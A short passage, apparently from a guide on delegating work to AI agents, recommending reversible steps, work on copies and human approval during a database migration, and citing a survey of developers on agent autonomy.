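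A company can rely less on the agent's confidence if it makes steps easier to undo. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, over half of the responses called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. For the migration, the company could keep the old database for a month after the move and let the agent work only on copies until a person approves the switch. Plan B already provides some of this protection because the old database keeps running beside the new one. The engineer can compare the two after each table, and a mistake will lose hours of work instead of the customer records.
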